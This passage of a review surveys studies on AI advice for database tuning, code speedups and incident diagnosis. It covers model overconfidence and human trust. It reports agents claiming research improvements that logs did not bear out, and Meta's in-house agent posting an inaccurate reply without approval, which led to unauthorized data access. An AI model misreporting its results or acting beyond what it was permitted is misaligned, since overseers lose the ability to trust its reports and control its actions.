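index, with `random_page_cost` at 4 = 3,000 × 4 = 12,000

index, with `random_page_cost` at 1.1 = 3,000 × 1.1 = 3,300

PostgreSQL reads the whole table at the default value and uses the index at 1.1. The change doesn't make the disk any faster, so it helps only if the new plan is quicker on that server.

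Published advice on this setting conflicts. *MCTUNER* (Yan, Xi and Hou, 2025) says that a value of 4 typically gives better performance, and that the manual's permitted range, from 0 to about 1.8 × 10^308, is far too broad to guide anyone. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats 4 as a leftover from spinning disks, which are slow to jump between pages, and puts the best value for solid-state drives closer to 1.1.

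Lin and colleagues found that the newer rule can fail too. They ran PostgreSQL 16 on virtual machines with solid-state drives and lowered the setting to 1.0. Throughput rose to 1.4 times its previous level on a write-heavy version of TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates order processing, but fell by 24% on a read-heavy version. An assistant told only that the server has a solid-state drive could correct the outdated default and still make the database slower.

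### Rules that leave out the other settings

A rule about one setting can also fail because of another setting. The PostgreSQL manual gives 25% of memory as a starting point for `shared_buffers`, which was 2 gigabytes on Lin and colleagues' 8-gigabyte machines. They applied the official guidelines and, separately, the rules of PGTune, a tool that turns such guidelines into settings. Both sets of rules slowed 7 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a benchmark of analytical queries, by more than 10%.

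The slower queries had to sort or aggregate a lot of data. The `work_mem` setting, which limits the memory for each sort, was still at its default of 4 megabytes, so the sorts spilled to temporary files on disk. The larger `shared_buffers` left the operating system less memory for caching those files. An engineer who asks only about `shared_buffers` is unlikely to mention `work_mem`, and an assistant doesn't need to know the `work_mem` setting to quote the 25% rule.

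Lin and colleagues looked for such interactions among 11 influential settings. For each pair, they measured throughput with both settings low, each one high in turn, and both high. The strength of the interaction is

|both high − only A high − only B high + both low| / average of the four

Suppose throughput is 100 with settings A and B both low, 120 with only A high, 110 with only B high and 90 with both high. Raising either setting alone increases throughput, but raising both reduces it. If the settings acted independently, raising both would give 130. The interaction is the shortfall of 40 divided by the four-case average of 105, or 38%.

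In the study, 33 of the 55 pairs exceeded 15%. That count is probably too high, because the researchers ran each combination only once and estimate that this quick screening roughly doubles the apparent strength. Still, an assistant that recommends several individually sensible changes may be recommending a combination nobody has tested.

A similar rule of thumb for MySQL, another widely used database, is to give 70% to 80% of the machine's memory to the buffer pool, the database's main memory cache. In *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a better result on the TPC-C benchmark at around 50%, which left more memory for other components. They also found that GPTuner, a tool that uses a language model to extract guidance from manuals, narrowed the permitted range for only 20 of the 44 MySQL settings they checked and found a suggested value for 8.

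Often the manual does not recommend a specific value. For example, `innodb_spin_wait_delay` affects how long a thread keeps checking a lock before it goes to sleep, and the manual says only that a higher value can save processor time but may lengthen responses. If an assistant recommends a specific value for this setting, the value did not come from the manual. Zhang and colleagues also argue that models are biased toward popular settings, which appear often in their training data, over important ones that few people write about.

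GPTuner took its ranges of values from the documentation. In Lin and colleagues' tests, between 19% and 32% of the configurations it tried on the small machines crashed the database or severely slowed it.

Giving a model more rules may not help either. Lin and colleagues added recommended values to the prompt of E2ETune, a system built on the small model Mistral-7B that proposes a whole PostgreSQL configuration at once. Its configurations then performed worse on all three workloads, even when the researchers considered the values correct. They think the model anchored on the numbers. *PLRTune* (2026) warns that hints from text are useful prior knowledge but can mislead the search for good settings when they don't match the context.

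General knowledge seems more reliable for deciding which settings to leave alone. In *LLM4Perf* (2025), Wang, Li and Ding had a model read the documentation of four programs and discard options unlikely to affect performance. For example, the documentation for the compression tool lrzip states that the option `-N` does not change compression speed. After these options were discarded, other methods of choosing configurations to measure produced better performance predictions than before in 410 of 448 comparisons.

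*DOT* (2026) adds that the most important database settings differ sharply between workloads, but reusing a list from another workload often reduces throughput only modestly. A roughly right shortlist is therefore still useful. This fits the x264 results, where the models could name the main options but could not reliably rank them or choose between configurations.

### Finding what makes code slow

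To make a program faster, someone has to find the slow part and improve it. Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025), in *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, tested both skills on 65 tasks from four open-source Java projects: the messaging system Kafka, the networking library Netty, the database query engine Presto and the data-structure library RoaringBitmap. In each task, a developer had already made the code measurably faster.

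The models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek R1. They received the original code with one of four levels of context:

- the code alone
- the code and the benchmark program that measures its speed
- the code and a written description of the performance problem
- the code, the benchmark and the description

The models could not run or profile the code. If a patch failed to compile or failed a test, they received the error message and could try again, but they got no feedback on speed. The researchers had already narrowed each project to the one to three files that mattered, which gave the models an advantage over an assistant answering an ordinary question.

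Between 57% and 67% of each model's attempts produced a patch that compiled and passed the tests. These patches usually made the code faster, but the developers' changes were better overall. When the gain was negligible, the most common reason was that the patch targeted the wrong problem. When the models were given only the code, 59% of the patches targeted something other than the bottleneck the developer had addressed. Giving the models the benchmark reduced this to 43%, and giving them a description reduced it to 5%.

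Even among patches that targeted the right bottleneck, the speedup varied with the approach. Patches that used the developer's approach made the code a median of 2.27 times as fast as the original. Those that targeted the same bottleneck in a different way reached only 1.11 times, barely more than the 1.01 times for patches aimed elsewhere. One researcher assigned these labels, and a second person who checked 40 of them agreed on 85%.

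Three tasks show how widely the results varied. The figures are speeds relative to the original code, so 2 means twice as fast and anything below 1 is slower.

| Task and model | Developer | Code alone | With benchmark | With description | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presto `bfb18d6`, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145,169 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 117,654 |
| Netty `5a9b28a`, DeepSeek R1 | 1.21 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
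| Kafka `922a95a`, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.28 | 1.14 | 8.81 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

In the Presto task, the program always ran a slow intersection calculation in full, and the developer's fix was to let it stop early. Gemini missed this when it had only the code, and also when it was given either the benchmark or the description as a hint. Its changes gained about 3% each time. It found the bottleneck only when it had both hints, and DeepSeek R1 never found it. The enormous speedup from stopping early is a best case, because for every task the researchers used the benchmark on which the developer's change did best.

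In the Netty task, the developer changed a queue to hand out the newest item first instead of the oldest, because the newest is more likely to be in the processor's fast cache. DeepSeek R1 instead diagnosed a thread synchronization problem and rewrote a heavily used method. The code then ran at about a third of its original speed. This worst result came from a prompt that included the description. Yi and colleagues suspect that the longer method prevented Java's compiler from applying an important optimization. The patch passed the unit tests, so an engineer would have had to measure the code's speed to discover the slowdown.

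In the Kafka task, Gemini sped up the code more than the developer did. Several threads were competing for a lock, and the developer split it so that they would wait for each other less often. Gemini found cases where the code did not need the lock, and skipping it there made the code 8.81 times as fast. The patch passed the unit tests, though such tests can miss rare timing faults in code that skips a lock.

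Gemini found this improvement only when the prompt included the benchmark but not the description. When the prompt included the description, its speedup was 1.26 whether or not the benchmark was there too, almost the same as the developer's. On another Kafka task, `aecd47b`, Gemini and DeepSeek R1 made the program about 2.5 times as fast when given only the code. With the description, their speedups were only 1.06 and 1.05, close to the developer's 1.05. A description may steer a model towards the fix its author had in mind, even when a better one exists. Two tasks are too few to tell how often this happens, and descriptions clearly helped across the study as a whole.

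### When a profiler has already found the slow code

Somewhat newer models still struggle even when the problem has already been diagnosed. *HPC-Bench* (2026), by Cui, Lim and colleagues, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, all released in 2025, on scientific and other computing-heavy programs. Profilers had already located the slow function in each program, so the models only had to rewrite it. The researchers collected ten rewrites per program from each model and checked whether each one compiled, gave correct results and ran faster.

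They report the chance that at least one of three rewrites is both correct and fast enough. If c of the ten rewrites qualify, that chance is

1 − C(10 − c, 3) / C(10, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. With two good rewrites out of ten, it is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A person who simply took the first answer would succeed only 20% of the time, so the published figures describe somebody who tries three answers and measures them all.

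The averages for 92 programs that had to run on a single thread were:

| Requirement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and no slower than before | 72% | 69% | 67% |
| Correct and at least 1.5 times as fast | 17% | 17% | 10% |

The models could usually produce something harmless within three tries, but rarely a large improvement. These results partly depend on the programs, since some may have had little room for improvement.

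When the models could also divide the work among threads, the chance of avoiding a slowdown with 16 threads fell to about 35% for Claude and GPT-5.1 and 27% for Qwen3-Coder. Of the 61 structurally simplest programs, 41 did not become even 5% faster on medium-sized inputs. Cui and colleagues mainly blame the time spent starting and coordinating threads. One function whose parallel version was slow originally took only 3.8 microseconds. If starting the threads takes 20 microseconds, the parallel version takes more than five times as long, however evenly it divides the work.

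The same technique made other programs much faster, including a matrix multiplication that became 49.6 times as fast. "Use more threads" is good advice for a long calculation but bad for a very short one, and an assistant cannot tell from the code alone how long a calculation will take on a particular input.

Some improvements depend much less on such facts. In a program for a graphics processor, Claude replaced a search that checked entries one by one with a binary search, which halves the remaining entries at each step. General knowledge of algorithms was enough to find this change, which made the program 21.9 times as fast. But only 39% of all the rewrites for graphics processors were correct, compared with 77% for single-threaded code.

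### Naming the cause of a fault

A fault report usually describes symptoms, and the same symptoms can have many causes. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can identify the cause from text alone. The researchers collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Engineers had written the reports after fixing the problems, so the researchers removed sentences that gave away the cause or the remedy. GPT-4.1 then condensed each report, and eight models had to name the root cause from the title and the condensed text.

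The models included GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and six open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The researchers scored the answers automatically by comparing them with the engineers' explanation. Average scores were between 0 and about 3 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, and between 77 and 82 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. The models therefore look like almost complete failures on BLEU-4 but close to successful on BERTScore. The newer GPT-5.2 scored slightly below GPT-4.1 on BERTScore for all five sources.

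People then checked 375 answers, covering 125 incidents and three of the models:

| Verdict on the root cause | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and precise | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Right, but incomplete or partly false | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Wrong, with invented facts | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 20 | 31 | 22 |
| Wrong for another reason | 28 | 37 | 38 |
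| No answer, for lack of evidence | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The models got 99 of the 375 causes right, or 26.4%, and only 7 of those answers were precise. They declined to name a cause just 16 times, and the classification counts those responses as incorrect, so it has the same flaw as benchmarks that reward guessing. The models did no better at suggesting fixes, getting 97 of 375 right.

An incident from July 2022 shows how a wrong answer can score well. For five and a half hours, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to their support cases. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers. The model answered that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". Those three cover so much of a typical web service that the answer would hardly help an engineer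 decide where to look.

Most explanations of incidents have the form "A happened because of B". The model copied A, the failed uploads, from the report and supplied a generic B. The answer still scored highly on the automatic measures because the copied words matched the engineers' explanation. Someone reading such an answer during an outage could also overrate it, since the accurate description of the symptoms makes the diagnosis look well informed.

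Nothing in the report on the uploads points to the load balancer, so even an expert could only have guessed. The second incident that Tran and colleagues print in full, a delay in Gmail deliveries, also began with a configuration change that is missing from its summary. In both cases, a useful reply would have been to ask what had changed shortly before the trouble started.

Examples of past incidents helped only a little. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five similar incidents with their causes, its average BERTScore rose by at most about one point on the three sources they report in detail. Past incidents can suggest which causes are common at a company, but not which one is behind a new incident.

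The 26.4% figure is approximate because the people who judged the answers had not worked on the incidents, and public reports contain only what companies choose to disclose. A model could also have seen some of these reports in training, which would make the task look easier than it is.

### Errors without a measure of confidence

None of these studies tested whether the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. Spieker and colleagues measured errors and how much the answers varied between attempts. Yi and colleagues and Cui and colleagues measured whether the code still worked and how fast it ran, and the database studies measured performance. Tran and colleagues used the models' confidence, but only to pick the top answers from the ten each model gave per incident. They did not report how often answers at a given level of confidence were right.

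The results therefore show that definite advice is often wrong, but not how overconfident the models were. Tran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 invented facts because it was overconfident. This is plausible, since it seldom declined to answer, but they did not measure its overconfidence.

The newest model in the studies of x264, Java code, scientific programs and incident reports is GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-6-Astra. A stronger model may well write better code or know more about how options combine, but it still can't read a load balancer's change history if the incident report leaves it out.

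### Five kinds of error

The mistakes in these studies fall into five groups, which can overlap in a single answer. One group is outdated facts, which a current manual is sometimes enough to correct. Correcting the other four usually requires information from the system itself.

| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rule misapplied | Giving MySQL's buffer pool 70% to 80% of memory on a workload that does better with about 50% | A trial of other values under the real workload |
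| Wrong bottleneck | Rewriting Netty's thread synchronization when the order of a queue was the problem | A profile before the change and a speed test after it |
| Ignored interaction | Raising PostgreSQL's `shared_buffers` while `work_mem` is too small for large sorts | A test of both settings together |
| Outdated fact | Treating a `random_page_cost` of 4, chosen for spinning disks, as right for a solid-state drive | A check of which hardware and version the advice assumes, then a trial |
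| Invented cause | Blaming a "backend service, API, or database" for a load-balancer change | Logs or a record of recent changes |

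## What changes when the assistant can measure the system

An assistant with access to server B could correct the advice either by tracing the waiting threads to the shared lock or by trying 128 threads under a test load and seeing each request slow from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds.

Access to a system can help an assistant find the deciding fact, test its recommendation, and judge how confident to be. The evidence is good for the first two benefits and much weaker for the third. Access can improve the assistant's advice without making its confidence more accurate, and a measurement helps only if it is relevant to the decision and the assistant interprets it correctly.

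### Tuning a database from its source code

Zhang and colleagues found that MySQL's manual often gives no value for a setting. Their tuning system, SysInsight, uses the database's source code instead. A program traces each setting through the code and lists the functions that the setting controls. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then reads those functions and suggests when to raise or lower the setting. While the database runs, a profiler shows which functions take the most time. SysInsight looks up the settings that control those functions, and the model proposes new values to try on the workload.

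For example, SysInsight's rule is to raise the lock setting `innodb_spin_wait_delay` by up to 10 when the function that puts threads to sleep accounts for more than 3% of the profiler's samples. The right direction depends on whether checking the lock or sleeping adds more overhead on a particular server, which the profile shows.

The researchers compared SysInsight with the manual-based GPTuner. Both used GPT-4o-mini, adjusted the same 44 settings and had 20 trials per session. Across three workloads, SysInsight reached its best configuration 7.11 times as fast on average, and that configuration performed 19.9% better than GPTuner's. Both systems could test their proposals, so SysInsight's advantage came from knowing what to try. SysInsight also had rules drawn from earlier trials on other workloads. But when the researchers switched those rules off and changed only the source of knowledge,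 tuning based on the code still gave better results on TPC-C than tuning based on the manuals.

Failed trials matter on a live shop because customers wait while the assistant experiments. On TPC-C and a second transaction workload, SysInsight tried only one configuration each that was worse than the default, while the other tuning methods lost more to bad trials than they gained from good ones. The gains would probably be smaller in practice, since every session started from MySQL's default settings, which many companies have already changed.

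### Giving the model a profile

*OPAL* (Zaeed, Islam and Inđić, 2025) gave GPT-4o up to three kinds of measurement of kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor: how close a kernel comes to the chip's limits, which lines of code spend time waiting, and which hardware counters best explain the running time. With only one kind, the average reduction in running time ranged from 19.34% to 52.3%.

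Those figures compare the new code with the original, so they do not measure how much the profile itself helped. GPT-4o proposed no changes when it received only the code, and the researchers left that result out of the comparison. The result is unusual, since the models that Yi and colleagues tested on Java often sped up code without any measurements.

The choice of measurement mattered a great deal. On a kernel called Accuracy, the chip-limit analysis and the line-by-line waiting times each led to a reduction of more than 45%, while the hardware counters led to only 1.2%. The first two indicated slow memory access, so GPT-4o added a keyword that tells the compiler certain pointers never refer to the same memory, which lets it rearrange the reads. The counters indicated a different inefficiency, and fixing it would have required a risky redesign.

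Misreading a measurement can also break the code. In one case, a vague description of a hardware counter led GPT-4o to choose a number conversion that gave wrong results. After the researchers clarified the description, it consistently chose the correct conversion.

*KEET* (Davis, Rydzy and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to explain a profile in words and another, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite the kernel using that explanation. The paper compares this with alternatives including the code alone, the code with raw profile data, and a rule-based analysis tool called DrGPU. KEET, with or without DrGPU's suggestions, produced the fastest code for 8 of 11 kernels. The margin was sometimes large (1.85 times the original speed against 1.32 for the best alternative) and sometimes negligible (2.10 against 2.09). These are the best results from repeated attempts. On multiple-choice questions about the kernels'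 performance, gpt-oss-120b scored 82% with KEET's explanations and 79% with the code and raw data.

The largest speedup was in a kernel that launched its threads in blocks of 16. The processor runs threads in groups of 32, so half of each group was idle. KEET's report identified this from the profile and recommended larger blocks. Larger blocks and changes to how the kernel used memory made it 14 times as fast. The best alternative also enlarged the blocks and made the kernel 12.4 times as fast.

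Across all the kernels, however, changing the number of threads or blocks slowed the code more often than any other kind of change. Davis and colleagues suggest that one profile is rarely enough to choose these numbers. Server A's owner has the same problem. Stack traces don't show how much spare capacity the remote service has, so the owner would have to test the change.

### When more measurements make the advice worse

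The cleanest estimate of what a profile adds comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*. GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 48 kernels under identical conditions except for the profile it received:

| Measurements given to the model | Average speed relative to the original |
|---|---|
| None | 1.197 |
| A set chosen at random | 1.215 |
| The best single set for all kernels | 1.314 |
| A set that AutoProfiler chose for each kernel | 1.379 |
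| The set that turned out best for each kernel | 1.573 |

A random set of measurements was barely better than none. AutoProfiler, the researchers' system, first measures how busy the computing units are and how much data moves to and from memory. It then picks the next measurements using a decision tree built from earlier rewriting attempts.

The case for choosing separately for each kernel is partly mathematical. If u(k, m) is the speed of kernel k after a rewrite based on measurements m, then

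average over k of [max over m of u(k, m)] ≥ max over m of [average over k of u(k, m)]

The left side uses the best set of measurements for each kernel, and the right side uses one set for all kernels. The two are equal only if a single set is at least as good as the others for every kernel. The table's last row probably overstates what perfect selection could achieve, because a model's rewrites vary from one prompt to another, and picking the best of several results would show a gain even if every set were equally useful.

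Wang and colleagues also varied the number of measurements. The average speed was 1.299 times the original with two, 1.370 with four, 1.261 with six and 1.231 with eight. The larger sets added random measurements to the chosen four, so the decline shows that irrelevant data can distract a model. A carefully chosen fifth measurement might still have helped. KEET showed a similar pattern with whole profiles, with results peaking at about 4 of the 48 available for one program and 16 of 75 for another.

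### Whether agents use the feedback

An agent (an assistant that uses tools to work through a task in steps) can also receive relevant feedback and use it poorly. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had three models write kernels over five rounds. After each round, each model received feedback on whether its code compiled, gave correct results and ran fast. It then tried to fix a faulty kernel or speed up a working one.

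The researchers used CUDA, NVIDIA's widely used language for graphics processors, and TVM IR, a much rarer language that the compiler TVM uses internally. On one group of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started out with 43% of its kernels correct in CUDA and 44% in TVM IR. By the fifth round it had reached 73% in CUDA but fallen to 35% in TVM IR. The other two models also generally improved in CUDA and got worse in TVM IR.

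Redko and colleagues think that feedback helps mainly when a model already knows the language well. They caution that the two tasks also differed in other ways, since the TVM IR versions, unlike the CUDA versions, started from a working program. An agent that tries to speed up working code will sometimes break it, so the decline is less harmful than it looks for anyone who keeps the best version so far.

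MetaSchedule, a conventional search program with no prior training to rely on, did better than the models on unfamiliar problems. It generates variants of a kernel, measures some of them and learns which look promising. On the benchmark's usual input sizes, the models' TVM IR kernels were roughly as fast as MetaSchedule's. On much smaller inputs, MetaSchedule's were faster in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

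Even a plainly stated fact may not change the advice. In another test, the researchers told models the exact input size and sometimes explicitly instructed them to pay attention to it. The models kept choosing much the same values for settings such as block size. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. With these standard values, a kernel could take up to 1.76 times as long as it would with the best values for that size.

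The models also explored too little when they searched by trial and error. Given 50 attempts to minimize an unknown function, they tended to propose points close to the best one so far. This worked on functions with many acceptable low points, where they beat a standard search algorithm on 82 of 100 problems on average. On problems based on physical systems, where good solutions were more isolated, they beat it on only 40 of 100. An agent tuning a database this way could settle on a modest improvement and never try the setting that matters most.

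### Diagnosing faults from live data

Access alone helps less with fault diagnosis, because a running system produces a lot of data, most of it about symptoms. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 300 faults in two cloud applications, MicroSS and the larger Online Boutique. The smallest model was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the largest was the 104-billion-parameter Command R+. The others were Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

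The models did not search through raw data. Automatic detectors had already turned it into alerts from three sources: logs (messages that the software writes), metrics (such as memory use) and traces (records of calls between services). The models could also consult a map of which components depend on which. They had to name the faulty component and the type of fault. Qwen3-32B was the best overall, and its first answer was right on both counts this often:

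| How the model worked | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Received everything at once, with no tools | 31% | 1.9% |
| Alternated between reasoning and using tools | 29% | 3.5% |
| Made a plan, then used tools | 24% | 2.4% |
| Random guess | 2% | 0.1% |

The model did far better than chance, but letting it investigate with tools made little difference. Smaller models often could not complete the investigation; Qwen3-4B failed to finish 87.3% of its runs when it had to plan first.

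Removing only the metric alerts made the models worse at locating the fault, and removing only the log alerts made them worse at identifying its type. But removing only the trace alerts often improved the diagnosis. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and models that focused on calls between services tended to overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

Riddell and colleagues then had GPT-5 look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the runs. The runs contained an average of 4.6 to 5.1 kinds each, depending on how the model worked.

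| Group | Failures | How common |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Invented evidence; too little evidence; events in the wrong order; unsupported causal claims; fixing on an early idea; invalid logic; self-contradiction | The first four had the highest average frequency of all |
| Fault diagnosis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence; selecting evidence arbitrarily | Similar across models |
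| Procedure | Keeping a belief after contrary evidence; treating imagined tool output as real; excessive speculation; repetition; arithmetic errors | Varied widely between models, but arithmetic errors were rare |

Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on an early idea, repetition, selecting evidence arbitrarily and keeping a belief after contrary evidence. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when one of these was present. Some may not cause the errors, since a difficult fault could produce both muddled reasoning and a wrong answer.

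These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so their accuracy figures no longer show what an assistant can do. In some cases, the alerts may also have lacked the fact needed for the right diagnosis. But the models also invented and misread evidence, which shows that a model can have relevant data and still give a diagnosis the data do not support.

### Confidence before, during and after the work

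The tuning studies measured whether the advice improved performance but not whether the models could accurately estimate how good it was. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. For each task, one agent tried to change a real software project, and tests checked whether it had succeeded. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. In one version, it gave its estimate before the work began and could read only the task and the existing code. In another, it gave its estimate afterwards and could also read the proposed change. In a third, it had to search the change for bugs before giving an estimate.

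| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after searching for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
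| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After reviewing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average, but the true rate was 22%. In all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, even though the reviewers had more information, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three faced the same 100 tasks.

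One example suggests how seeing the work could mislead a reviewer. The task was to support a new dark-mode option in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was that, without an outside reference, it was hard to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath. After reading a plausible change, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82% without checking the setting's name, and the change failed.

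The reviewers could read files but not run code or tests, so this part of the study shows how more reading affects confidence, not how more measurement does. In a closer test, agents estimated the chance of success partway through an attempt, after seeing the steps the working agent had taken so far. Their confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 31 points of overconfidence a quarter of the way through to 10 points of underconfidence at three quarters, while its AUROC, a measure of how well its estimates separated successes from failures, dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

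Searching for bugs helped more. In one case, an ordinary reviewer looked at a one-line change that added a field to a list and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another function would still leave the field out of the response, and the change did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, searching for bugs lowered confidence almost equally on good and bad work, so it reduced overconfidence but did not improve how well the model ranked good work above bad.

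### Mistaking a measurement for an improvement

Agents that run their own experiments can still draw the wrong conclusions from them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) examined the records of 119 runs in which agents tried to improve language models, design chips or beat a record for training speed. The agents included recent models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. When the researchers compared the agents' claims with the logged results, only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

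Shi and colleagues also checked whether the agents learned anything from their experiments. In one run, an agent launched 62 experiments, but only 30 led to a conclusion that it did not later withdraw. It never read some of the results, and it rejected others after reading them. These rates may not carry over to server advice, because a language model did much of the classification and the research tasks are more open-ended than choosing a thread count.

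An agent can mistake random variation for an improvement. Suppose a server's measured throughput varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2%, and an agent tries 20 changes that have no effect. The best of the 20 results will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so that change will typically look 3.7% faster. If the agent keeps it and builds on it, later experiments will rest on a false belief about what worked. Retesting only the winning change would usually expose the mistake, because the second result was not picked for being the highest of 20.

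SysInsight attaches confidence to advice in another way. It scores each tuning rule by the share of past uses that improved performance, and updates the score after every trial. The rule for `innodb_spin_wait_delay` scores 0.74. This figure is calculated from recorded outcomes, unlike a percentage that a language model writes, but it also depends on careful measurement. If SysInsight counted every tiny gain as an improvement, a change with no effect would score about 0.5 from random variation alone.

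## How people respond to confident technical advice

An assistant that can't change a system itself does harm only when somebody acts on its wrong advice, as people did at Amazon and Meta in March 2026.

### Advice from an old wiki at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had several outages within about a week. Amazon says that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have. The company describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", apparently because it blames the engineer's error and the weak containment. It also says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that it has updated its internal guidance.

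Press reports suggest a larger role for AI. Roytburg (2026) summarizes two of them in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, and the second left this out. CNBC reported a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

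Amazon mentions only the wiki as a source of the advice and has not said whether the tool could also inspect the live system. Comparing the wiki with the current system would probably have exposed the error, but it is not public whether the engineer tried. Amazon has also not disclosed the wording of the advice, how confident it sounded or which outage it contributed to.

### An unapproved reply at Meta

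The incident at Meta began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes what followed:

1. An engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyze the question.
2. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it.
3. An employee acted on the answer, which was inaccurate.
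4. For almost two hours, Meta staff could access company and user data that they had no authorization to view.

Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The engineer did not review the reply before it appeared, and the employee who followed it did not verify it. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that other checks by that employee would have prevented the incident. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that other security issues also made the incident more severe.

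The spokesperson also said that the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the reply came from a bot. Meta has not disclosed the wording of the advice or whether the agent could inspect the affected system.

These incidents show that engineers sometimes act on wrong AI advice, but not whether confident wording persuaded them to. Experiments can test that by changing the wording while keeping the answer the same.

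### How wording changes belief in an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, usually, an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models.

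In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, compared with the models' token probabilities, which participants could not see.

| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
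| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The participants did only slightly better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence contained useful information that their explanations did not convey.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their replies with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. A separate group of 179 participants were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain or the explanation was longer. Longer explanations didn't make them better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply gave only the answer and one of the three phrases. An engineer could likewise put more trust in advice to give a server more threads just because the explanation is long and detailed.

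The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the estimates from cases where the two agreed. These estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

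### Hedges help when they mark the wrong answers

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's proposal at each turn of a shared task. The researchers added hedges only to the 36 turns on which the AI was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

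A real assistant cannot hedge this precisely, because it cannot identify which of its answers are wrong. Another version therefore based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty, which placed them on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall, though neither drop was statistically significant. These hedges may have made people more cautious in general, but they did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

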